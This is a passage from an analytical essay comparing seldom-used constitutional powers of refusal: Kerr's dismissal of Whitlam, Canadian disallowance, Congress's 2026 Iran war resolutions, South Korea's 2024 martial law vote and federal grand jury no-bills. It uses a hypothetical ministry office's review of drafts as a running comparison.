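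Australians still dispute whether Kerr was right to dismiss Whitlam. Kerr argued that a prime minister who cannot get money from parliament must resign or call a general election, and that if he does neither, the Governor-General has a duty to dismiss him. The chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, had advised Kerr in writing that he could dismiss Whitlam. Critics answer that a government needs the confidence of the House and not the Senate, that the money had not yet run out, and that Kerr should have warned Whitlam. On the day he was dismissed, Whitlam had gone to see Kerr to ask for an election for half the Senate, which might have ended the deadlock.

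Kerr kept his plan secret because he feared that Whitlam would ask the Queen to replace him before he could act. This fear was reasonable, but the secrecy denied Whitlam a last chance to call a general election himself. Fraser's victory does not settle the argument, since a voter could dislike what Kerr did and still prefer Fraser's party.

Kerr faced protests for the rest of his term and left office early, in 1977. The power he used remains in the constitution, which Australians can change only by a referendum that wins a majority nationally and in most states. Constitutional lawyers still appear to take such powers seriously. Twomey (2025), in *The Reserve Powers in Times of Political Crisis*, examines crises of 2018 and 2019 in which the Governor-General or the Queen might have used them, including a challenge to the Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull.

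### Personal conscience and the duty of an office

Baudouin and Henri objected on grounds of conscience to taking part themselves, so Belgium's ministers and Luxembourg's parliament could fully satisfy them by arranging for the law to pass without their approval. Kerr's reason, that a government without money could not continue, applied to anyone in his post, so finding someone else to sign the papers would not have answered it.

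Other people can check a claim of duty against the constitution, earlier cases and legal advice, and may accept it even if they dislike the result. A parliament may respect a king's faith, but it has no reason to prefer his view of abortion to its own.

Three cases can't show how much this difference mattered, because Kerr also had a Senate majority that agreed with him, another prime minister ready to take office and an election coming. Baudouin and Henri each faced a parliament that supported the bill he opposed and ministers who were willing to work around him. Kerr's argument from duty probably helped most with officials who had no strong view of the dispute and needed a reason to obey Fraser.

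The health ministry's office would be in a better position than either monarch if it refused draft 401. It could point to a cross-reference that switches off a dosage check, and anyone who knows the rules could confirm the fault.

### Canada's power to cancel provincial laws

Canada's federal government can cancel, or *disallow*, any law passed by a province. According to Dalwood's *Original Powers*, the province sends a copy of the law to the Governor General, who then has one year to annul it by an order made with the federal cabinet. The law stands if the federal government does nothing.

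Albert counts 112 uses of this power. Green (2019), in *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's 'Anti-Religious Symbols' Act?*, and Dalwood both say 121, but the breakdown Dalwood takes from Albert's earlier work adds up to 112: 65 by 1896, 31 more by 1920 and 16 more by 1943. The last law cancelled was Alberta's ban on selling or leasing land to "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a Christian group whose members hold property in common. According to Green, the federal government cancelled it for intruding on its powers over enemy aliens, not for violating anyone's rights.

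Courts have since taken over most of this work. When the federal government doubts that a provincial law is constitutional, it can ask the Supreme Court for an opinion. Albert notes that by 1990, 84 percent of such requests concerned federalism disputes, the kind that disallowance once settled.

An attempt to revive a related power failed. A province's lieutenant governor, who represents the monarch, can *reserve* a bill, which leaves the decision to the federal government. Albert dates the last use to 1937, but Frank Bastedo, the lieutenant governor of Saskatchewan, reserved a bill on mineral contracts in 1961. The federal government had not asked him to, and it approved the bill within weeks.

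Albert considers disallowance dead. Peter Hogg, a leading scholar of Canadian constitutional law, wrote that convention had "probably" nullified it, and a Senate committee said in 1980 that it was incompatible with a genuine federation. Green also cites James Hurley Ross, who considers the power alive because no prime minister has declared it obsolete. Pierre Trudeau said in 1975 that he would use it only in rare cases, but he did not repudiate it. The Supreme Court said in 1981 that the power had fallen into disuse but remained legally available.

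Much of this disagreement is about who has to reject a power for it to lapse. The provinces and a Senate committee have rejected disallowance, but the power belongs to the federal cabinet. If a convention requires the agreement of those it restricts, as Ross assumes, rejection by everyone else is not enough. But eight decades without a disallowance are evidence of what federal governments believe they may do, even if no prime minister has stated that belief.

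Dalwood also argues from history that Canada deliberately kept disallowance as a check on the *notwithstanding clause*, which lets a legislature keep a law in force even if it conflicts with certain Charter rights. In 1971 Trudeau offered to give up disallowance if the provinces accepted a charter of rights, but he withdrew the offer ten years later when they insisted on the clause. The negotiations show that the federal government thought the power worth keeping, perhaps only for bargaining. They are weak evidence that later governments feel free to use it, since none has disallowed a law protected by the clause.

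Dalwood also argues that a written provision never lapses, because citizens must be able to appeal to the text against current practice. American scholars have a similar dispute. Issacharoff and Morrison, in *Constitution by Convention*, want courts to presume that long-settled government practices are permissible and to require fresh justification for departures from them. Prakash, in *Against Constitution by Convention*, denies that practice is a legitimate way to amend the US Constitution. He chiefly objects to politicians who take powers that nobody gave them, but if practice cannot add a power, it presumably cannot remove one either.

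Albert follows the British constitutional scholar Ivor Jennings, who thought a convention needs a good reason. The best reason for leaving disallowance unused is that courts now decide whether provincial laws are constitutional, but this reason weakens when a province uses the notwithstanding clause to limit what courts can do. Vermeule rejects Jennings's requirement because people need conventions most when they disagree about reasons. In his view, a convention against disallowance could bind the federal government even where the clause limits the courts.

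Recent calls to use the power concern such cases. In 2019 the columnist Andrew Coyne and others wanted the federal government to cancel a Quebec law that bans some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Green thought this unlikely and cited another columnist, Chantal Hébert, who called disallowance the "nuclear option" because it could enrage Quebec. In 2024 Dalwood proposed that the government disallow laws that rely on the notwithstanding clause to restrict transgender people's rights, such as Saskatchewan's 2023 law requiring parental consent before younger pupils change their names or pronouns at school. The government did not use the power in either case, and the one-year deadline for cancelling each of those laws has passed.

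### Whether disuse alone destroys standing

Disuse alone does not destroy a head of state's standing to use a power. No Governor-General had dismissed a federal government in the 74 years before Kerr did, yet his dismissal took effect within hours. Bastedo's reservation of a bill failed, although the previous reservation had been only 24 years earlier.

How long a power has gone unused seems to matter less than how often its holder passed up a chance to use it. Before 1975, no Australian government had tried to stay in office while the Senate withheld its money. When the opposition threatened to withhold it in 1974, Whitlam called an election. Kerr's predecessors had therefore never passed up a chance to dismiss a government in that position. By contrast, Canada's federal governments have let stand many provincial laws they could have cancelled, and a British monarch passes up a chance to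 refuse assent with every bill. Albert's requirement that disuse be conscious reflects this difference.

The Australian case is an imperfect test. Many Australians already knew that a dismissal could happen, because the governor of New South Wales, Sir Philip Game, had dismissed the state's premier, Jack Lang, in 1932. A power that has never been used may also be easier to use than one its holders have abandoned, because nobody has publicly renounced the unused power. The same doubt applies to the South Korean case, in which the president obeyed the National Assembly's 2024 vote against martial law.

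Using a reserve power successfully can also make it harder to use again. No Governor-General has dismissed a federal government since Kerr, and any who considers it must expect some of the anger he faced.

If the ministry's first 400 drafts were all sound, the office had no good reason to refuse any of them, but its colleagues may still conclude from the 400 signatures that it will sign anything. It could reduce that risk by announcing in advance which faults would make it refuse a draft. Refusing a faulty 401st draft would then look like carrying out a duty it had already accepted.

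## The US Congress and the Iran war, 2026

Everyone agrees that Canada's constitution still contains the power to disallow provincial laws, but they disagree about whether the federal government may use it. The US Congress has a different problem. It may certainly object to a war, but most lawyers think the procedure it wrote for ordering troops out of one is invalid. In June 2026 both chambers completed that procedure for the first time and directed President Donald Trump to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, but he did not do so.

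### A veto without the president's signature

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. In 1973, after President Richard Nixon had bombed Cambodia without authorisation, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, a statute, over his veto. It restricts presidents who send forces into hostilities that Congress has not authorised, in two main ways. First, the president must generally end the hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them, so Congress can stop a war by doing nothing. Second, under section 5(c), the president must remove the forces at any time if Congress directs it by *concurrent resolution*. This requires Congress to act, but a simple majority of each chamber is enough, because a concurrent resolution does not go to the president for signature or veto.

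Ten years later, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in immigration law. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country, and the House of Representatives cancelled that decision on its own, as the statute allowed. The Court held that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but is never presented to the president. According to *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026), no court has ruled on section 5(c), but most lawyers think it is unconstitutional for the same reason.

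A *joint resolution* avoids this problem because it goes to the president like an ordinary bill. But a president who wants to continue a war will veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The president can therefore keep fighting with the support of just over a third of either chamber. If Congress had passed its June 2026 resolution as a joint resolution, by the same votes, it would have been 67 votes short of an override in the House and 16 short in the Senate.

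Justice Neil Gorsuch described the same difficulty in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorise Trump's tariffs. In a separate opinion, he warned that if courts read a doubtful law as giving the president a power, Congress may find it almost impossible to take that power back, because presidents will veto any bill that does so. Congress never gave away the power to declare war, so his warning applies only by analogy, but overriding a veto takes the same two-thirds vote in both cases. The tariff case also shows that a court ruling can restrain a president without that vote. Importers had paid the tariffs and could easily prove their losses, so courts heard their claims. Opponents of a war have usually found it much harder to get a ruling.

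### Half a century without a completed veto

Before 2026 the House passed three concurrent resolutions directing a withdrawal, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020. All three stalled in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In one case Congress authorised a limited operation the next day. In the other two, the apparent objection was that the text did not use the verb "remove", which appears in section 5(c). The committee would probably have resolved that objection if it had wanted to use the power.

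The rules also made it hard for the two chambers to act together. After *Chadha*, Congress created a fast procedure for joint resolutions in the Senate, but the House kept its fast procedure only for concurrent ones. Opponents of a war therefore tended to force votes on concurrent resolutions in the House and joint resolutions in the Senate. Both chambers did pass joint resolutions against American involvement in Yemen in 2019 and against hostilities with Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed them.

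Presidents' lawyers have used this record to argue that presidents have often used force abroad without approval, that Congress has seldom objected, and that this long practice helps define what the Constitution allows. They conclude that a president may act alone if an operation serves important national interests and is too limited to count as a war. Scholars dispute both the history and the conclusion. But if the argument is sound, each operation that Congress does not oppose makes the next one easier to defend, and a formal objection has legal value even if the president ignores it.

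### The votes of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump predicted a war of four to five weeks. Congress had held 21 votes on ending it by 19 November, and these were the most important:

| Date | Chamber | For and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213–214 | Resolution failed |
| 30 April | Senate | 47–50 | Resolution failed |
| 19 May | Senate | 50–47 | Joint resolution left committee |
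| 3 June | House | 215–208 | Concurrent resolution passed |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Same concurrent resolution passed |
| 24 June | Senate | 47–50 | Joint resolution failed to advance |
| 23 July | House | 214–208 | Second concurrent resolution passed |
| 23 July | Senate | 47–49 | A similar resolution failed |
| 15 September | House | 220–204 | Third concurrent resolution passed |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | A House-passed resolution failed |
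| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | The House's third resolution failed |

Anderson attributes the shift in May and June to the war's unpopularity, its continuation past the 60-day limit and the success of Trump-backed challengers against sitting Republicans. Members who had lost renomination had less to fear from Trump. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, for example, voted for the June resolution about a month after losing his primary.

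The Senate majority on 23 June also depended on the chance absence of two Republicans. Four other Republicans supported the resolution and one Democrat, John Fetterman, opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*. Mitch McConnell was in hospital and Dave McCormick was on Air Force One with the president, according to Rimmer (2026), *Senate walks back rebuke of Trump over Iran war*. If both had been there and voted no, the vote would have tied 50–50 and the resolution would have failed.

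The majority lasted one day. At a lunch on 24 June, Trump berated Republican senators, saying the vote had weakened his position in talks with Iran. Cassidy complained to him that the public had not been told what was going on. That afternoon the vice president and Trump's special envoy gave Cassidy what he called a "thorough briefing", and in the evening he voted against advancing the joint resolution. Rand Paul, another of the four Republicans, voted "present" because Trump had asked him to consider the negotiations. The second vote concerned a different measure, so the first resolution remained valid as an act of both chambers.

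### A war that had officially ended

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April. On 1 May, when the 60 days ran out, Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had terminated, according to Takshashila Institution's *Analysing US Congressional oversight over the Iran war*. If he was right, he had not missed the deadline, and there were no hostilities for the June resolution to end.

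This position became much harder to defend in July, when the ceasefire collapsed and American bombing resumed. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* reports that the administration now seems to treat the later strikes as new hostilities with their own 60-day clock. The article, by former government lawyers who oppose the war, calls this "salami-slicing" and says administrations of both parties have done it.

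If the theory is right, a president can fight for as long as he likes by pausing before each deadline. The 60-day limit was supposed to end hostilities by default unless Congress authorised them, but it has little effect if the president decides when hostilities start and stop. The resolution has a similar weakness, because it lets forces stay to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack, and Trump describes the whole war as defensive.

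### Whether the resolution binds the president

Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who introduced the June resolution, says it is binding. The statute's wording plainly supports him, and the law professor Michael Glennon has argued that the Supreme Court could limit *Chadha* to its facts or treat war differently. The veto in *Chadha* changed one man's legal rights by cancelling his permission to stay in the country, whereas a vote against a war that Congress never authorised might be a refusal of consent on a matter the Constitution assigns to Congress. *Just Security* considers this reading possible but doubts that the present Court would adopt it.

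Administrations of both parties have argued that a measure the president never had a chance to veto can't impose a duty on him, whatever its subject. Trump called the June vote "poorly timed and meaningless". CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who backed one resolution in September, voted against the next in November because it was "just a statement from Congress".

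*Chadha*'s reasoning supports the administrations' view that the resolution is not law, but the resolution can still matter in court. When the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Anderson and Just Security both argue that the June resolution is evidence of that will. It also undermines the claim that Congress has accepted presidents' wars by staying silent.

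The later votes weaken this evidence. The Senate has rejected every Iran resolution it has voted on since 23 June, so a judge could reasonably conclude that Congress is divided. But the Senate has declined to repeat the order and has not withdrawn it, and neither chamber has voted to authorise the war.

### The lawsuits

Courts usually decline to decide disputes about wars, saying that the elected branches should settle them or that the people suing can't show a direct injury. A concurring opinion in *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 treaty case, suggested that courts might step in once Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse". Some later courts have treated a resolution by Congress as a sign of such an impasse. The Supreme Court has suggested that Congress or one of its chambers may be able to sue where individual members cannot.

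Meeks therefore filed a resolution in July that would require the House's Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to sue. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, supported the effort (DeCamp, 2026, *Rep. Massie Joins Democrats in Attempt To Sue White House*). Congress still had not sued by early September, when Common Dreams reported on the campaign for a lawsuit in *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*. Johnson has shown no interest in suing. Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and could then authorise a suit without the Senate or the president.

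NIAC Action, a private group that represents Iranian Americans, sued on 24 September and asked a federal judge to declare the war unconstitutional, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*. It relied at first on harm to its members' relatives in Iran. Eight Iranian civilians who had lost family members joined the suit in November, which may make the injury easier to prove. On 4 December the plaintiffs asked for a ruling without a trial, according to Common Dreams' *Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault Unconstitutional*. The group did not initially ask for an order to stop the fighting, so even a victory might produce only another statement that the president could dispute.

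### Political effects

Congress tried to revive its veto with the June resolution, but Trump ignored it and was bombing Iran again within weeks. Congress lacked authority in the eyes of the American forces who would have had to carry out its order. They obey the president, and no court had ruled that the resolution was law. In Australia in 1975, by contrast, officials accepted that the Governor-General had replaced the prime minister, whatever they thought of the decision.

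The vote still had some effect. The president spent a lunch attacking the senators responsible for it, which suggests he did not think it was meaningless. The vote also got Senator Cassidy a briefing he had wanted, although he withdrew his support for the next resolution the same day.

It is harder to tell whether the votes helped Democrats win both chambers in November. About six in ten voters called the military action the wrong decision, according to WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*. The votes put Republicans on record as supporting an unpopular war, but fuel prices had also risen sharply, and voters would have noticed that even if Congress had not voted on the war.

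Resolutions can also build a coalition for later laws. Supporters of the Yemen resolution could not override Trump's veto in 2019, but they then put limits on American involvement into the annual defence bill. Trump accepted those limits because he needed the rest of the bill.

### Informal vetoes and the power of the purse

Congress has long used such dependence to keep vetoes that courts would not enforce. Louis Fisher, a specialist in the separation of powers, argued in *The Legislative Veto* (1993) that the practice survived *Chadha* because agencies wanted flexibility and committees wanted control. His best example is NASA. Congress capped spending on NASA's programmes but let the agency exceed the caps if the appropriations committees approved. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan said he would treat such committee vetoes as void. The House committee responded by proposing to remove both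 the veto and the permission to exceed the caps. NASA would then have needed a new law each time it wanted to exceed a cap. NASA's head instead promised that the agency would not exceed the caps without the committees' approval.

That promise had no legal force, but NASA had to ask the same committees for money every year. A president fighting a war depends less on Congress, at least until supplies run low. In 2026, the fighting continued even though the administration's requests for tens of billions of dollars in extra war funding stalled.

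Forbidding the use of money is stronger than refusing more of it. Starting in 1973, Congress used such bans to force Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia. Just Security points out that federal law bars officials from spending money on purposes Congress has not funded. A funding ban would therefore apply to the officials who pay for the war as well as to the president who orders it. But the ban would have to become law, so Trump could veto it.

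The government's funding runs out on 11 December 2026, which gives the war's opponents a better default than they had in June. If Congress passes nothing, much of the government shuts down, and Republicans need some Democratic votes in the Senate to prevent that. ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump’s war in Iran* (2026) describes a proposal by the Democratic senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley to ban spending on offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorises them, while allowing defensive ones. In return, Democrats would approve money to replace munitions used in the war. Some Republicans were interested, and the two parties were still negotiating on 5 December.

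Threatening a shutdown is a clumsy way to restrict the war. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) reports Rosa DeLauro's point that a shutdown would not end the war. DeLauro is expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee from January. A shutdown would also hurt people who have nothing to do with the war, so the president may doubt that Democrats would go through with it.

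The blockade of Iranian ports is the hardest point in the negotiations. Kaine and Duckworth consider it an offensive operation, while Trump says he will keep it as long as necessary. It had redirected 163 ships by 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran insists that the Strait of Hormuz will stay closed until the United States meets seven conditions, and Trump says he no longer needs a deal. The ban would exempt defensive operations, and Trump calls the war defensive, so the Republican senator John Kennedy thinks any agreement would be a "fiction". A court might reject Trump's description, but it would first have to agree to hear the case.

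Democrats in the new Congress will not have enough votes to override a veto on their own either. They have won 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. If every member votes, they will need at least 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives. They can pass another concurrent resolution without any Republican votes, but Trump has already ignored one. They have more leverage over funding bills, because he needs their consent to get the money he wants.

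## South Korea's National Assembly and martial law, 2024

South Korea's National Assembly has a power over martial law much like the one the US Congress tried to use over the Iran war, but with a stronger legal basis because it is in South Korea's constitution. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, giving the army wide powers and banning political activity. The Assembly voted against it less than three hours later, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

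### A clause with one bad precedent

Article 77 of the constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war, an armed conflict or a similar national emergency. Its fifth paragraph requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly has a single chamber with 300 seats, so a demand takes 151 votes however many members attend, and a member who can't reach the chamber has the same effect as one who votes no.

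After the Assembly votes to end martial law, the president still has to lift it, following a meeting of the State Council, his cabinet, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'*, published that night. The Supreme Court ruled in 1955 that the Assembly's demand had no effect until the president acted, according to the same newspaper's *Supreme Court*. The rule was only in a statute until it entered the constitution in 1962, so the ruling may no longer apply. If it does, the default favours the president at both stages, because martial law continues until 151 members object and then until he lifts it.

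No martial law was in force between January 1981 and December 2024, so the Assembly had no occasion to use this power for almost 44 years. An earlier Assembly had used the statutory version in May 1952, during the Korean War. President Syngman Rhee, who wanted voters instead of the Assembly to elect the president, had imposed martial law on Pusan, where the government was then based. A United Nations commission (1952) reported that more than 50 of the 183 members were in detention by the second day, most of them because military police had towed their bus to a police station. On 28 May the Assembly voted 96 to 3 to end martial law. Rhee ignored the vote, as Trump did in 2026, and kept martial law for two more months. By then the Assembly had agreed to direct presidential elections.

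### The night of 3 December

*A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) reports that Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. He accused the Assembly of paralysing the state with budget cuts and 22 impeachment motions, and said he was acting against pro-North Korean forces. Members and other citizens hurried to the Assembly, where about 1,900 police officers were blocking the entrances. Some members climbed over the walls. Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the main opposition Democratic Party, did so live on YouTube.

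At 11:25 p.m. the army chief, Park An-su, became martial law commander. He banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, although the constitution does not let a martial law commander restrict the Assembly. Around midnight, more than 200 soldiers landed on the Assembly grounds by helicopter. Staff blocked the doors with whatever they could find. At about 12:45 a.m. soldiers broke second-floor windows and climbed in, and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers.

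At 1:01 a.m. the members in the chamber voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law. The soldiers began leaving soon afterwards. The Speaker, Woo Won-shik, announced that the declaration was now void, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly votes unanimously to repeal martial law*. By the reasoning of the 1955 ruling, however, the declaration was still in force, and nobody could be sure that Yoon would give way. To Vima describes members waiting in the chamber and protesters outside. At 4:27 a.m. Yoon said on television that he had withdrawn the troops because of the Assembly's demand, and three minutes later the State Council approved the end of martial law.

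### Why the refusal worked

The members had a simple question to answer. South Korea was not at war, and its government and courts were working normally. Yoon's main complaints were about the Assembly's own votes, which the members knew at least as well as he did. They needed no experts and had no long document to read, so two and a half hours was enough. The health ministry's office might not find the faulty cross-reference in draft 401 in that time.

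The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court upheld a finding that Yoon had tried to create the conditions for martial law by ordering drones to fly over North Korea to provoke it. Yoon denies this and says the flights were a response to North Korean provocations. If the North had attacked in response, the Assembly's decision would have been much harder, because members would have had to judge a real emergency using facts that came mostly from the president and his generals.

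The Assembly also had credibility, partly because members from both sides opposed martial law. The Asia Business Daily's *Kukhim, Including Choo Kyung-ho and 91 Others, Abstain from Vote* counts 18 members of Yoon's People Power Party among the 190 who voted to lift it. The other 172 votes would have been enough, but the 18 made it difficult to dismiss the vote as an opposition plot. The party's leader, Han Dong-hoon, also said that soldiers and police could no longer lawfully enforce martial law.

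Legal wording alone can't explain the success, because Rhee had a similar legal duty in 1952 and ignored it. One difference is that the crowds in Pusan in 1952 mostly demonstrated against the Assembly, many of them not by choice, while the crowd in 2024 came to protect it. Censors also kept most criticism of Rhee out of the press, whereas in 2024 the country could watch the soldiers on live television. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. But the crowds and press coverage were not the only differences, since Rhee was also governing in the middle of a war and his duty was not yet in the constitution.

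Many South Koreans also knew what martial law had meant before. *History of Korea's martial law declarations* (Lee, 2024) reports that martial law lasted 440 days after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee in October 1979, and that General Chun Doo-hwan took power during that time. In May 1980 Chun extended it nationwide and violently suppressed an uprising in Gwangju, in which hundreds of people, possibly thousands, died. The 2024 decree closely resembled the decrees of that period, so people who remembered them could understand it without legal explanation.

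The soldiers' commanders had a legal reason to remember 1980 as well. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that Chun's extension of martial law was insurrection, partly because troops had occupied the Assembly building and controlled members' access. South Korean law punishes people who merely take part in an insurrection as well as those who lead it. That may be one reason the soldiers hesitated, though they may also simply have been unwilling to drag legislators out of a room in front of cameras.

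### What nearly stopped the vote

The Constitutional Court's judgment, printed in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, describes a direct attack on the Assembly's ability to vote. Yoon called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered officers to block all access to the building. Yoon told the head of the army's special forces, among others, to "break down the door and pull out those inside" because too few members had arrived for a valid vote. The defence minister had the Speaker and the party leaders traced for possible arrest.

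Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Kim Hyun-tae, a special forces colonel, said he had been ordered to stop more than 150 members from gathering. His superiors evidently realized they could keep enough of the Assembly's majority out of the room instead of having to defeat it. American diplomats thought Rhee was doing the same in 1952, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

The vote was 190 to 0, but it needed 151 votes to pass, so it would have failed if soldiers had removed 40 of the members present. The soldiers got into the building only about 16 minutes before the vote. With another half hour, 200 determined soldiers might well have removed that many.

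Confusion in the president's party also reduced attendance. Its floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, first called its members to the Assembly and then to the party's offices, several hundred metres away. About 50 of them waited there during the vote. Choo said they had tried and failed to enter the Assembly, and that not voting was his own decision. One of the 18 who voted complained that the changing instructions had confused members, most of whom opposed martial law.

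Yoon argued that he had declared martial law only to warn the public about the opposition, and that he was ready to respect the Assembly's vote. He did lift martial law about three and a half hours after the vote, and nobody on the arrest list was detained that night. But the Constitutional Court rejected his explanation because he had used soldiers and police to obstruct the Assembly. He had no need to empty the chamber if he only wanted to send a warning. He more likely complied because he had run out of options than because he accepted the Assembly's right to refuse.

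### An unused power in an active body

The Assembly had not used its power to end martial law in decades, but it was used to opposing Yoon. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats. Members had introduced the impeachment motions he complained about and passed bills that he sent back. Shortly before he declared martial law, the budget committee approved a budget that contained only cuts, for the first time in the country's constitutional history. The Constitutional Court thought the Assembly should have shown more tolerance and restraint.

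The opposition already had leaders, an organised majority and practice in voting together against Yoon, so it only had to apply that habit to a clause it had not used before. Nobody in the opposition had to overcome a habit of trusting him or wonder whether a refusal would look strange. In the health ministry's office, by contrast, both the power and the people who hold it have been inactive.

By a rough calculation, the vote to lift martial law would have failed if the president's party had held the majority. About 90 percent of the members from other parties voted that night, compared with one in six from his party. If his party had held 171 seats, as the Democratic Party did, and both groups had voted at the same rates, there would have been about 144 votes, seven too few to lift martial law. Police kept some members out, so attendance is an imperfect measure of willingness. Yoon would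 also have had little reason to declare martial law against an Assembly his own party controlled, though a president with a friendly majority might want emergency powers for another purpose.

The Korean case is therefore good evidence that a clear power can survive decades without use. Like Australia's Governor-General before 1975, the Assembly had not passed up chances to use its power, because no president had given it one since 1981, so the case is weak evidence that people who have approved everything for years can suddenly refuse.

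### Removal, trials and new rules

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December 2024, when most members of his party walked out. A second vote passed on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than the required two thirds. At least 12 of these must have come from his party, because the opposition had only 192 members. The vote suspended Yoon from office, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on 4 April 2025. Lee Jae-myung, who had climbed the wall to enter the Assembly during martial law, won the presidential election that followed.

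In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). An appeals court is due to rule on Yoon's life sentence in January 2027. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence in the first of his martial law cases to reach it, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In the drone case, the appeals court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23.

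Courts have also convicted officials who made preparations for him. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years over martial law* (2026) reports that one of the former minister's crimes was telling the head of the prison service to check how much space the prisons had. The appeals court reduced his sentence from 25 years, but a nine-year sentence is still a strong reason for a future minister to refuse such orders.

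In July 2025 the Assembly changed the Martial Law Act to prohibit anyone from obstructing members entering the building, as BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis* (2025) reports. Soldiers and police now need the Speaker's permission to enter. The government must also give the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting on martial law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop*. Another president might break this law, as Yoon broke the constitution in 2024, but it gives soldiers at the gate a simple rule to check orders against.

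A proposed constitutional amendment would have gone further by reversing the default. Martial law would have ended immediately if the Assembly voted against it, or after 48 hours if the Assembly had not approved it (Daily Maverick, 2026). A president could then gain only two days by keeping members out of the chamber, though that is long enough to arrest opponents. In a real invasion, the rule could also end martial law because members were unable to meet. The amendment needed 191 votes in May 2026, when the Assembly had 286 members, but the People Power Party boycotted the session and only 178 attended (Son, 2026, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*). In July the new Speaker, Cho Jung-sik, proposed preparing another amendment in 2027 (Ryu and Choi, 2026, *Korea's national assembly speaker proposes constitutional amendment on martial law*). Until one passes,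 ending martial law against a president's wishes requires 151 members to reach the chamber.

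## Federal grand juries in the United States, 2025 to 2026

The US Constitution requires a grand jury's approval before the federal government can try someone for a serious crime, unless the defendant waives it. A proposed charge fails unless 12 jurors vote for it, so absences count against the government, whereas they helped the president in South Korea, where ending martial law took 151 votes. For decades, federal grand juries almost always approved the charges, but since the summer of 2025 they have refused several of the cases that President Trump's Justice Department most wanted to bring.

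### How a grand jury decides

A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, whom a court summons from the local community. A prosecutor drafts the formal charge, called an *indictment*, and presents the evidence for it. No judge is in the room, and the jurors normally hear nothing from the suspect or a defence lawyer. They decide only whether there is *probable cause* (reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime), not whether the suspect is guilty. Lawyers call a refusal to indict a "no bill" or "no true bill".

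The same jurors meet several times a month for months or even years. Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries* (2026) calculates that federal grand juries indicted nearly eight people in an average session in fiscal year 2024. Sessions last about four hours, or about half an hour per person indicted. A juror who attended three sessions a month for a year would help indict nearly 300 people, not far short of the health ministry's 400 approvals.

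### Six refusals in a year

In fiscal year 2016, the last for which the government published a figure, grand juries indicted 55,227 defendants and refused to indict six people, or about one refusal for every 9,200 defendants indicted. Pew puts the average at 15 refusals a year over the ten years to 2016.

Other published rates look different because they use other totals:

| Year | Refusals | Total | What the total counts |
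|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6 | 55,227 | Defendants whom grand juries indicted |
| 2016 | 6 | 155,615 | Suspects in all criminal matters that prosecutors concluded |
| 2010 | 11 | 162,000 | "Proposed indictments", but probably criminal matters |
| 2007 | 23 | 68,413 | Criminal cases that federal authorities began |

Just Security's *Zero Evidence* divides refusals by the number of criminal matters and reports a refusal rate of 0.004 percent for 2016. That total is too large for the purpose because prosecutors declined to prosecute 16.4 percent of those suspects, and magistrate judges, who handle minor cases, disposed of another 37.2 percent (Motivans 2020, *Federal Justice Statistics, 2016*). Most of the rest of the table comes from Zelinsky and Reiser's *The Grand Jury Strikes Back* (2025), for 2010, and Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026),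 for 2007. Refusals were extremely rare whichever of these totals is used.
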